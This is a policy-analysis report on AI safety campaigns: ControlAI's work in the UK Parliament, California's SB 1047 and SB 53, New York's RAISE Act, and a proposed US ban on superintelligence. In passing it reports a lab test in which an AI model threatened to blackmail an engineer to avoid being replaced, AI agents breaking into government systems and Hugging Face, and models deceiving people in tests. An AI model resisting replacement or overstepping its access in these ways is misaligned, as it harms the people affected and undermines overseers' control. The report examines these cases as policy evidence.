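| The Big Ask | A climate change law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |

On this measure ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. ControlAI had a harder task in one respect, because MPs already knew about climate change and the European Union, while many had never heard of superintelligence. The Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth ran, had a far larger staff and got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs. It achieved its aim when Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008.

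Personal briefings seem to have produced most of ControlAI's signatures. Its British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, which lgonza credits with 5 to 10 signatures. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with about one for every two meetings with politicians who did not already support the campaign. The comparison understates the emails' effect if they also persuaded MPs to accept meetings, and García Martínez thinks they made the issue more salient. Still, the comparison suggests that sending many messages cannot replace explaining an unfamiliar problem in person.

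### From regulation to a ban

ControlAI's supporters were soon discussing stronger measures. In January 2026, the House of Lords held two debates that touched on superintelligence, one on an international moratorium. In March, Labour MP Alex Sobel and about ten colleagues from several parties proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the amendment as potentially providing the first legal definition of superintelligence.

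On September 8 Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the UK. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted the bill and that bills from individual members very rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers then asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the ban, but the government declined, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

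Fewer Westminster politicians backed the ban than the earlier statement, which had 93 names by May. Some of the statement's signatories may have refused to go further, or ControlAI may not yet have reached them. Still, more than 70 people signed the letter, including 15 former ministers, so a radical demand does not repel every experienced politician.

Supporters of the campaign do not all want the same policy. One supporter's article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025), argues for a law that would cover only the most powerful systems and leave specialised AI free to develop. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who has led the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026) that success would mean "serious and significant investment" in British AI as well as guardrails.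 A warning about extinction can evidently attract politicians who also want their country to build more AI.

Sobel has supported moderate and radical measures at the same time. Six days after he introduced the bill for the ban, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which he chairs, called for a broader and more conventional AI law and a single regulator (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). But the committee's members had probably settled most of their report before he introduced the bill, so its recommendations are a poor test of whether a ban discredits moderate proposals.

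In November the Welsh MP Ben Lake, who had signed ControlAI's statement, secured the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). ControlAI's campaign has clearly helped to put superintelligence on Parliament's agenda. It is much harder to say whether the campaign made regulation more likely, because the debate also followed a year of alarming incidents, including AI agents breaking into government systems, and there is no similar parliament without such a campaign to compare it with.

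### Do radical ideas put officials off?

ControlAI's experience suggests that politicians are bad at predicting what other politicians will tolerate. García Martínez recalls that when the group showed its draft statement to several MPs and staff, they all said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The taboo may have persisted because everyone believed it existed. This is a reason to be cautious when insiders say a demand is too extreme, although these insiders were commenting on a word in a statement whose policy was moderate.

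None of the policymakers Akash spoke to complained about radical ideas, which suggests the same thing. But Akash asked them about meetings in general, and they may not have complained because few visitors had ever asked them for a ban. Akash also spoke to too few people to rule out a sizeable minority who object. Even if Akash had spoken to 30 randomly chosen policymakers and heard no complaints, as many as one in ten policymakers could still object to radical ideas.

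Politicians also want to know what they can do. One parliamentarian interrupted a ControlAI briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now brings up practical steps earlier in the conversation. Even a radical organisation may therefore have to make moderate requests in its meetings. A campaigner who wants a global treaty can still ask a legislator to put a question to a minister or support an amendment.

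American congressional offices may react differently from British parliamentarians. By spring 2026, ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress but had briefed staff in more than 90 offices, so its American audience was mostly aides. Levin's worry about busy officials who judge a proposal by its supporters applies more to an aide deciding whether to pass on a request than to a member who has spent an hour discussing it. There is no comparable count of congressional offices that became more or less willing to support a moderate bill after a briefing.

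### Which parties want to restrict AI?

Parliamentary speeches show where support for restrictions is strongest, at least on the subject of work. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) draws on about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A language model identified 5,317 speeches about AI and work and classified the policies that speakers proposed. Its classification of speeches as relevant or not matched a human coder's in almost 98 per cent of test cases.

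Speakers talked far more about encouraging AI than restraining it. Investment and support for adoption made up 55 per cent of the policy responses they mentioned, regulation and restriction 22 per cent, training 21 per cent, and compensation for workers 2 per cent. The largest group of calls for regulation concerned copyright, the creative industries and the media rather than dangerous AI.

Radical-left parties were the clearest supporters of restriction. About nine in ten of their speeches that took a view on AI's effect on work described AI as a threat. Green parties proposed regulation about as often as investment, and social democrats leaned towards investment. Radical-right parties sounded much like mainstream conservatives and mostly described AI as an opportunity.

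This pattern suggests a risk for campaigners who build support for AI safety around lost jobs. If most legislators hear demands for restrictions from the radical left, those on the right may come to associate all AI regulation with their opponents. ControlAI's statement presented superintelligence as a threat to national security and attracted Conservatives as well as Labour members. The security argument may not explain this support, because ControlAI also met politicians privately and chose whom to approach. The pattern also makes Bricmont's sympathy for PauseAI less surprising, since she belongs to a Green party.

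The findings on the right also show the limits of studying speeches about work. The conservatives who helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws were mostly worried about subjects other than work. A populist politician could, for example, oppose AI companies over child safety and still describe AI as good for jobs.

Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and to favour investment, even after Chueri and Törnberg accounted for ideology, country and year. Politicians may change what they say once in office, because ministers have to answer for economic growth. Parties that are more enthusiastic about technology might also be more likely to win power. Whatever the cause, campaigners cannot assume that an opposition party will keep its promises to regulate once it governs.

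### What persuades regulators?

Agency regulators are not elected, so they have less to fear from a large volume of messages than legislators do. US agencies must usually invite public comments before issuing a rule and must consider those they receive. A large campaign can therefore ensure that an agency receives its message and still not change the rule.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. It also cites evidence that mass-comment campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules, while businesses and other well-resourced commenters have more. But agencies often cite comments without acting on them, perhaps to protect themselves in court. A study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of citations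 to comments accompanied no change to the binding text.

Tran and colleagues then examined comments sent to agencies about AI. They began with 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information, and removed more than 10,000 that were under two pages long. Individuals had written about 80 per cent of those. They also removed duplicates from organised campaigns, which left 2,664 substantial comments.

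In comments of the same length, universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and legal sources than businesses did. This undercuts the idea that AI companies dominate the comment process by overwhelming officials with technical studies. A small group that wants testing rules can compete with a company on the quality of its evidence, even with a smaller lobbying budget.

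The study measured what commenters supplied, not whether agencies acted on it. Companies may cite less research because regulators already depend on them for information about their own models, or because they argue their case in private meetings. Still, the evidence suggests that a pause campaign would influence a regulator more by submitting a well-sourced account of how to test a dangerous model than by arranging 10,000 identical comments. Regulators cannot impose a pause unless the law allows it, so a demand for one is better directed at legislators.

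### Ministers and company executives

ControlAI has had much better access to ordinary parliamentarians than to ministers. lgonza used official disclosures covering late 2024 to the end of 2025 to count ministerial meetings, and found at least 530 with the AI industry and its supporters and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies, and the count does not show what those meetings achieved. But a minister who hears mainly about investment has little reason to think a ban proposed by a backbencher is urgent.

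ControlAI says it has also briefed the prime minister's office, and its supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. Former ministers can lend a campaign credibility, but they no longer have to defend the government's growth plans. The evidence on governing parties suggests that persuading current ministers will take more than a good briefing. Pressure from their own MPs might persuade them, particularly after an accident, but nobody has measured its effect on AI policy.

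Company executives face different incentives. A peer who opened one of the January debates, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026), said that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had told Davos he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. A protest outside his office cannot meet that condition, because it doesn't stop his competitors. The California privacy law suggests that executives are more likely to respond to a credible threat of stricter legislation, which would bind their rivals too.

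## Did calls for a pause help or hurt the AI laws of 2023 to 2025?

Calls for a pause helped get officials' attention in 2023, and there is little evidence that they defeated any particular bill. Opponents of California's SB 1047, the most ambitious American AI safety bill of the period, used fears of extinction against it. But the governor who vetoed it gave other reasons, and the laws that followed passed only after their sponsors accepted much weaker terms.

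### The warnings of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The signatories included Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. No leading company paused training.

Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was far too short, and he published his TIME article within days. When a reporter at a White House briefing quoted his prediction that everyone on Earth would die, people in the room laughed.

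The one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May had a better reception. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it proposed no particular policy. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which made it hard to dismiss as the view of outsiders.

### What officials cited in Brussels and Washington

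The pause letter cannot have started the European Union's AI Act, because the European Commission had already proposed the law in April 2021. The letter could only have influenced the rules for general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which the original proposal hardly covered.

In April 2023, about a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act published a reply to the letter. They distanced themselves from its more alarmist claims but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and they promised rules for it. They responded to a radical demand by offering a moderate law, which is close to what pause campaigners hope for.

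However, EU governments had already added general-purpose AI to their own draft in December 2022, before the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute had lobbied for that change, so the same organisation made the radical demand and did some of the quiet work on the moderate law.

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, read the extinction statement to the European Parliament and called for international cooperation on AI. Two months later France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. They were concerned about innovation and the prospects of European companies, including Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which were lobbying against the rules. In December the negotiators kept binding rules and added extra duties for the largest models. The final Act did not include a pause, but its preamble reflects the worries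 behind the letter by mentioning models that escape human control or copy themselves.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is weaker evidence that the campaigners helped. Its opening lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security as reasons to act, and does not mention extinction or a pause. Later sections do cover some of the campaigners' concerns. The order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its definition of a dangerous model included models that could evade human control through deception. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, said that the president had also become more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI.

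In both places, officials referred to experts' warnings much more readily than to the pause some of those experts wanted. This is consistent with the warnings making AI a more prominent issue, but it does not show that the demand for a pause made other rules look mild.

### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. As of June, the bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. No model that large existed yet, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024).

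Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The developer could not have released it if an unreasonable risk remained. The bill also required outside audits, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and identity checks on customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

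SB 1047 was still a moderate proposal, but it went well beyond the later transparency laws because it could have kept a model off the market.

The committee's analysis is the clearest case of officials citing the 2023 warnings as a reason for a specific law. It quotes the pause letter at length, then the extinction statement, and lists famous signatories of both. The committee concluded that the need to respond to these dangers was "evident" and backed a bill that would not have imposed a pause. But California's legislators were receptive to such ideas before ChatGPT. In 2018 they endorsed a set of principles from a Future of Life Institute conference, one of which says that risks from AI could be catastrophic or existential.

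The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, more than a year after Yudkowsky's article. If the article's talk of airstrikes on data centres had made legislators unwilling to support AI safety bills, the vote should have been much closer.

### How opponents tied the bill to extinction

Nineteen business groups had registered their opposition to the bill by June. Most had no particular interest in existential risk. They included groups representing insurers and petrol stations, and the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members supply roadworks equipment. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, called the bill vague, technically impractical and too risky for start-ups. The Chamber of Progress argued that it would protect the largest companies from new competitors.

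Other opponents attacked the fear behind the bill. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that such regulation depended on an illusion of existential risk spread by "a handful of delusional think-tanks". Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from San José, said that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected problems such as misinformation and discrimination. Her criticism probably did more damage than LeCun's, because it came from Wiener's own party and gave people who wanted AI regulation a reason to oppose this bill.

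Opponents could have made this connection without the pause campaign, because one of the bill's three sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement.

Some opponents also made SB 1047 sound like a ban. An early version let developers avoid most of its duties by certifying that a model was safe before they trained it. The Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22 that "illogically prevents them from training frontier models altogether". The committee removed the clause and felt obliged to explain that the bill created no licensing system and did not ban models above a certain size. The Chamber's argument was about the bill's shutdown and release rules, not about anyone's call for a pause. Those rules themselves made the bill easy to mistake for a ban, so what looks like assimilation may not be.

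Wiener narrowed the bill again in August. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed. Both chambers passed it at the end of the month. According to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, SB 1047 had become the top target of Silicon Valley's lobbyists and had made politicians such as Nancy Pelosi nervous about crossing the industry.

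### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to basic uses of a large model whether or not the setting was risky. He also said that regulation should rest on more evidence.

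He did not mention a pause. He wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe and that he disagreed with people who saw "no problem here to solve". Two weeks earlier, however, he had told a technology conference that some risks from AI were demonstrable and others hypothetical, and that he could not solve for everything. That remark resembles Lofgren's complaint and is the best evidence that doubts about extinction contributed to the veto.

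Newsom's main written objection to SB 1047, that it covered only the largest models, does not explain his later behaviour very well. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves most of its duties for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. He did so even though business groups again argued that small models can be dangerous, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. The biggest difference between the bills is that SB 53 demands less of companies, which suggests that the burden on companies mattered more to him than the focus on large models.

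### The laws that passed

Wiener also wrote SB 53. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still moving through California's. The table lists the RAISE Act's final terms.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Prevent critical harms, and withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report on new models | Publish a safety framework |
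| Outside audits | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | A new state board | Existing agencies | A new office in the financial regulator |
| Status in late 2026 | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

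Under SB 1047, the first fine for a model that cost $1 billion in computing power could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

Companies won many of these concessions late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists changes that Wiener made to SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. He dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million. He raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors.

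New York's law shrank in a similar way. Legislators passed a version with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that they amend it, because she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Most of the changes copied California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

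New York opened its registration system for developers in November 2026, and an Illinois law takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's attorney general has also set up a unit to enforce the RAISE Act. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump warned them not to.

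### Did SB 1047 make the later laws look modest?

Officials and companies compared SB 53 with SB 1047 and found it mild, as we would expect if a contrast effect helped the newer bill. The Assembly committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch". Anthropic told the committee that it had considered the lessons of SB 1047 and preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". This time, it supported the bill before the final votes.

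Some trade groups softened their positions too. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which had opposed SB 1047 outright in June 2024, said they would oppose SB 53 unless legislators amended it further. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed SB 53.

But SB 53 really was milder than SB 1047, so a company would have had less reason to fight it even if the earlier bill had never existed. Showing a contrast effect would require evidence that people judged the same provisions more favorably because they remembered SB 1047. The trade groups' letter is evidence against such an effect, since they still called a $1 million fine excessive even though the earlier bill could have cost them far more.

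New York's RAISE Act provides a rough test of the same idea. Its original fines matched those SB 1047 would have imposed on a model costing $100 million. If SB 1047 had made such fines look reasonable, Hochul might have accepted them. Instead, she seems to have compared the bill with SB 53, which Newsom had signed three months earlier. A mild law can therefore lead politicians to weaken a stricter bill, much as an extreme proposal is supposed to make people more open to strict rules.

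Even a clear contrast effect would be weak evidence about calls for a pause, because SB 1047 was itself a moderate bill. It might support the narrower claim that campaigners should start with a strict version of the law they want, as Mactaggart did with privacy.

SB 1047 helped SB 53 more clearly in another way. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that he would consult experts on what to do instead. Their report came out in June 2025, and Wiener based SB 53 partly on its recommendations. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) calls the report a roadmap. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047, was one of the report's three leaders. She and her colleagues praised the new law in the governor's office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025). A governor who vetoes a bill while saying he shares its aims is under some pressure to offer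 an alternative, whether or not the bill changed what anyone considers extreme.

### Did pause advocacy sink SB 1047?

According to this explanation, calls for a pause had made SB 1047 look extreme, and Wiener succeeded in 2025 by distancing himself from them. If so, we would expect opponents and officials to have cited those calls when they rejected the first bill, and Wiener to have avoided the people and ideas associated with a pause in the second.

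Part of the record fits this explanation. The Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored SB 1047 but not SB 53, which Encode, Economic Security California Action and a newer group, Secure AI Project, sponsored. The Assembly committee quoted the pause letter in 2024 but left it out of its analysis of SB 53. That analysis relied more on the governor's experts and on laboratory tests, including one in which an AI model threatened to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Legislators may simply have had better evidence by then, but an expert report is also easier to defend than a call for a moratorium.

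The rest of the record fits poorly with the idea that calls for a pause hurt these laws. Neither Newsom's veto message nor the trade groups' arguments in the 2024 analysis mention such calls. In its statement on the veto, CalChamber (2024) called efforts to promote AI safety "critical" and objected that this bill would have stifled innovation. SB 53 kept much of the subject matter that critics had mocked, including models that evade their developers' control, and the committee still cited the extinction statement in support of the bill.

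The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, was also on the public list of SB 53's supporters. The wider movement was no quieter than before. In September 2025, after the legislature had passed SB 53 but before Newsom signed it, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book that called for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. In October, the institute launched a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act two months later.

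So Wiener and his sponsors took a quieter approach, but the people demanding a pause did not. The laws' success fits the radical flank experiments, in which radical demands barely changed support for moderates. It fits much less well with the claim that such demands make moderate laws impossible.

Radical demands could still have hurt in ways that left no record. For example, SB 53 might have kept its audits if nobody had asked for a pause. But companies had obvious financial reasons to want the audits removed, and so far nobody has identified a legislator who attributes their removal to the pause campaign.

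### Did small steps build on one another?

Levin's strategy of collecting small wins is known as a ratchet, because each step is supposed to hold and make the next one easier. Companies that already write safety reports, for example, have less reason to object to an auditor reading them. If the ratchet works, modest laws should survive, spread and become stricter.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order, but its threshold of 10^26 operations survived in state bills. The threshold appeared next in SB 1047, then in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Several of SB 1047's supporters had described that bill as building on the order and on companies' voluntary promises to the White House.

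The state laws fit the prediction better. New York borrowed California's definitions, and Illinois enacted similar requirements. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A law that some of the industry's usual allies can accept is less likely to be reversed.

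By late 2026 legislators were also trying to make the laws stricter. *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that a second RAISE bill would require independent audits and might limit the computing power that AI companies use. In California, two bills introduced in December would go further than SB 1047. One would have the state assign evaluators to frontier developers and let officials suspend a model's training. The other would let officials limit the computing power that companies devote to frontier research. Encode and Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53, are sponsoring both bills, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

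The ratchet therefore explains more of the record than either of the other accounts, but these bills are only proposals. They also follow a year of alarming incidents, and a lawyer quoted by Newsweek attributes the new mood to those incidents and to falling public trust in AI. Legislators might have written similar bills in 2026 even without SB 53. A federal law could also undo the state laws all at once. Congress is considering a draft that would override state rules on the development of AI models for three years, and a longer moratorium nearly survived in the Senate in 2025.

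The ratchet also does not settle the argument about a pause. A state with the power to suspend training can legally impose a temporary pause on a company, but it may have gained that power through small steps, loud demands or both.

### Why the sequence cannot establish a cause

All three bills passed their legislatures, so whether they became law depended on the governors, Newsom for two bills and Hochul for one. Three decisions are far too few to separate the effect of pause advocacy from other influences, including the governors' ambitions and their relations with technology companies.

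Much else changed between Newsom's two decisions. SB 53 imposed lighter duties and smaller fines, and his own experts and a leading AI company supported it. Researchers had also published more evidence of AI models deceiving people in tests. Any of these changes could explain why he signed. The state Senate's votes on the two bills are also hard to compare. It passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 and SB 53 by 37 to 0, but at that stage SB 53 mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing centre. Wiener added the transparency rules after the vote.

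The events of 2023 are also hard to interpret because ChatGPT's release the previous November may have caused both the warnings and the laws. It alarmed scientists, who wrote open letters, and politicians, who wrote rules for general-purpose AI. If the release caused both, the rules would have followed the letters even if no politician had read them. Some officials quoted the letters, but people often cite an authority for something they already intended to do.

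Expert warnings and the demand for a pause also arrived together. When Russell signed the pause letter, officials learned both that a respected scientist was worried and that he wanted a pause. The later extinction statement contained a warning but no demand, and politicians found it easier to quote. That suggests the warning had most of the effect in 2023. But some readers may have found the statement reasonable because they had already seen the pause letter and Yudkowsky's article.

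Researchers could narrow the possibilities by interviewing the governors' staff, particularly about which groups the staff associated with each bill. They could also compare many state bills with similar provisions, from states with and without active pause campaigners. No one appears to have published either kind of study.

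## What happened to moderate proposals once a ban on superintelligence reached Congress?

Moderate proposals multiplied after a ban on superintelligence reached Congress in September 2026, and some were stricter than earlier ones. But their sponsors mainly cited break-ins by AI agents into other organisations' systems. The leading moderate bill stalled over preemption, which had divided legislators months before Sanders proposed the ban. By early December Congress had not passed a general AI safety law, so there is no vote to show whether the proposed ban helped or hurt the chances of passing one.

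### From the Superintelligence Statement to two bills

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. In its 2023 letter the institute had asked companies to stop work already under way, but the new statement concerned a kind of AI that nobody had built. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Glenn Beck, whose thriller had popularised the Overton window.

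Sanders was already using the campaigners' earlier demand for a pause. Earlier in 2026, he and Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a halt to building AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. Their announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quoted the 2023 pause letter's call for governments to impose a moratorium. It also quoted Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying they would support slowing down if others did too. The letter's radical demand was therefore still useful to legislators three years later, even though no leading company had obeyed it.

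On September 3, Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Five days later, Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill in the British Parliament. Sanders and Casar introduced the full text of their bill on September 23. Their permanent ban goes further than the 2025 statement, which said when a prohibition could end.

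### What would the American bill do?

The bill has separate rules for superintelligence, for systems with traits that might lead to it, and for the most advanced AI in general.

| What the bill covers | How it defines it | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI that exceeds humans in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Permanent ban |
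| "Precursor" systems | AI with any one of six listed traits, such as the capacity to deceive humans or to help design biological weapons | Ban |
| Advanced AI | Systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations | Pause until a new department sets rules, then federal approval |

According to the bill's summary, as reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the threshold for the pause is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A company training a model with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore have to stop under the federal bill, but the main duties in the state laws would not apply to that model. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the new Department of Artificial Intelligence.

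Companies that broke the rules would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compared to the prison terms for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, the department could also inspect companies' premises and data centres, and change the definition of advanced AI as the technology improved.

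The main definition seems to have narrowed before the bill reached Congress. The sponsors' first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Stan describes the final text as covering systems that beat humans on most of those tasks. The first version would have covered a system that only equalled human experts, but the final text might not.

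### Does the ban cover AI that already exists?

Del Schlangen argued in Reason in November that the bill would outlaw today's leading models. It forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six precursor traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they warned that existing models could already automate such research and get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is also a listed trait. By Sanders and Casar's own account, companies already have systems that the bill would ban.

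The sponsors could reply that they do want to stop today's most dangerous models. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to make its model legal. But that could be very hard, because a model that writes software well can probably also help with AI research. The sponsors call the pause temporary, but it might never end for such a model.

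Schlangen also objects that the bill does not define its term "recursive self-improvement" (AI repeatedly designing better AI). The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so an engineer who ignored signs that a model had a forbidden trait might be prosecuted even if the trait was unintended.

Other objections would apply even to a perfectly drafted ban. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, called the ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Critics also say a pause in the United States alone would let China catch up. Roll Call reported that Casar acknowledged opposition, including from some in the technology industry, to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such an agreement a goal of US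 policy but start the domestic pause immediately.

### Who supports the ban in Congress?

The ban's best-known supporters in Congress are progressives. Ocasio-Cortez has backed it, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said after the November elections that a pause and a ban should be at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day one". Wilkins describes the bill as gaining support but is unsure whether more moderate Democrats will join.

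The bill faced "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Democrats won control of Congress in November, which improves the chances of a hearing or a vote. But Trump can veto the bill, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers.

Sanders also had the next presidential election in mind. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he told Wu (2026) in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. A bill that cannot pass may still affect what candidates promise, but that effect would be hard to distinguish from their response to AI itself. Several possible 2028 candidates were already releasing AI plans in the weeks before the bill appeared. Newsom signed an order on September 18 to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies.

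By November Casar was also discussing a smaller measure, telling the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI to improve AI, might attract Republicans. This resembles the popular version of the Overton window. But such a ban would still restrict development severely, and nobody has yet shown that Republicans would support it. Casar had posted "Ban RSI" a day after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, published an estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, so the estimate may have influenced him more than the slow progress of his original bill did.

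### The FRONTIER Act before and after the ban

Several moderate measures appeared before the ban, which limits how much of the recent activity it can explain.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early June | Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan publish a draft AI safety bill |
| July | The public learns of attacks by OpenAI's agents |
| Late July | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and an AI "kill switch" bill |
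| September 3 | Sanders and Casar announce the ban, and OpenAI releases its Astra model |
| September 16 | Ten House members demand urgent action on AI |
| September 23 | Sanders and Casar introduce the ban |
| September 29 | Trump and AI companies sign the White House accord |
| October 16 | Politico publishes Anthropic's draft bill |
| November 30 | Burnham calls for humans to keep control of AI |
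| December 3 | The White House announces deadlines for outside auditors |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft by Obernolte and Trahan, which people who wanted stronger rules attacked immediately. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Within a week, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as split between compromise and sweeping rules. The ban gave supporters of sweeping rules another bill to back, but it did not create the split.

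House members also proposed a stricter measure in July, six weeks before Sanders announced the ban. It would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models, and they presented it as a response to the OpenAI hack (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The hack had therefore made legislators willing to propose an emergency shutdown power before the ban was announced.

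Two weeks after that announcement, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a letter asking House leaders to act. Obernolte and two other Republicans were among the ten signatories. In *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), Trahan's office said the letter was a response to the OpenAI agents' attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to later warnings from AI researchers. The letter urged Congress to respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur". Neither the office's announcement nor the passages it quotes from the letter mention the ban. Legislators trying to make the FRONTIER Act look mild could easily have pointed to the ban, but they may have avoided mentioning it to keep the Republicans' support.

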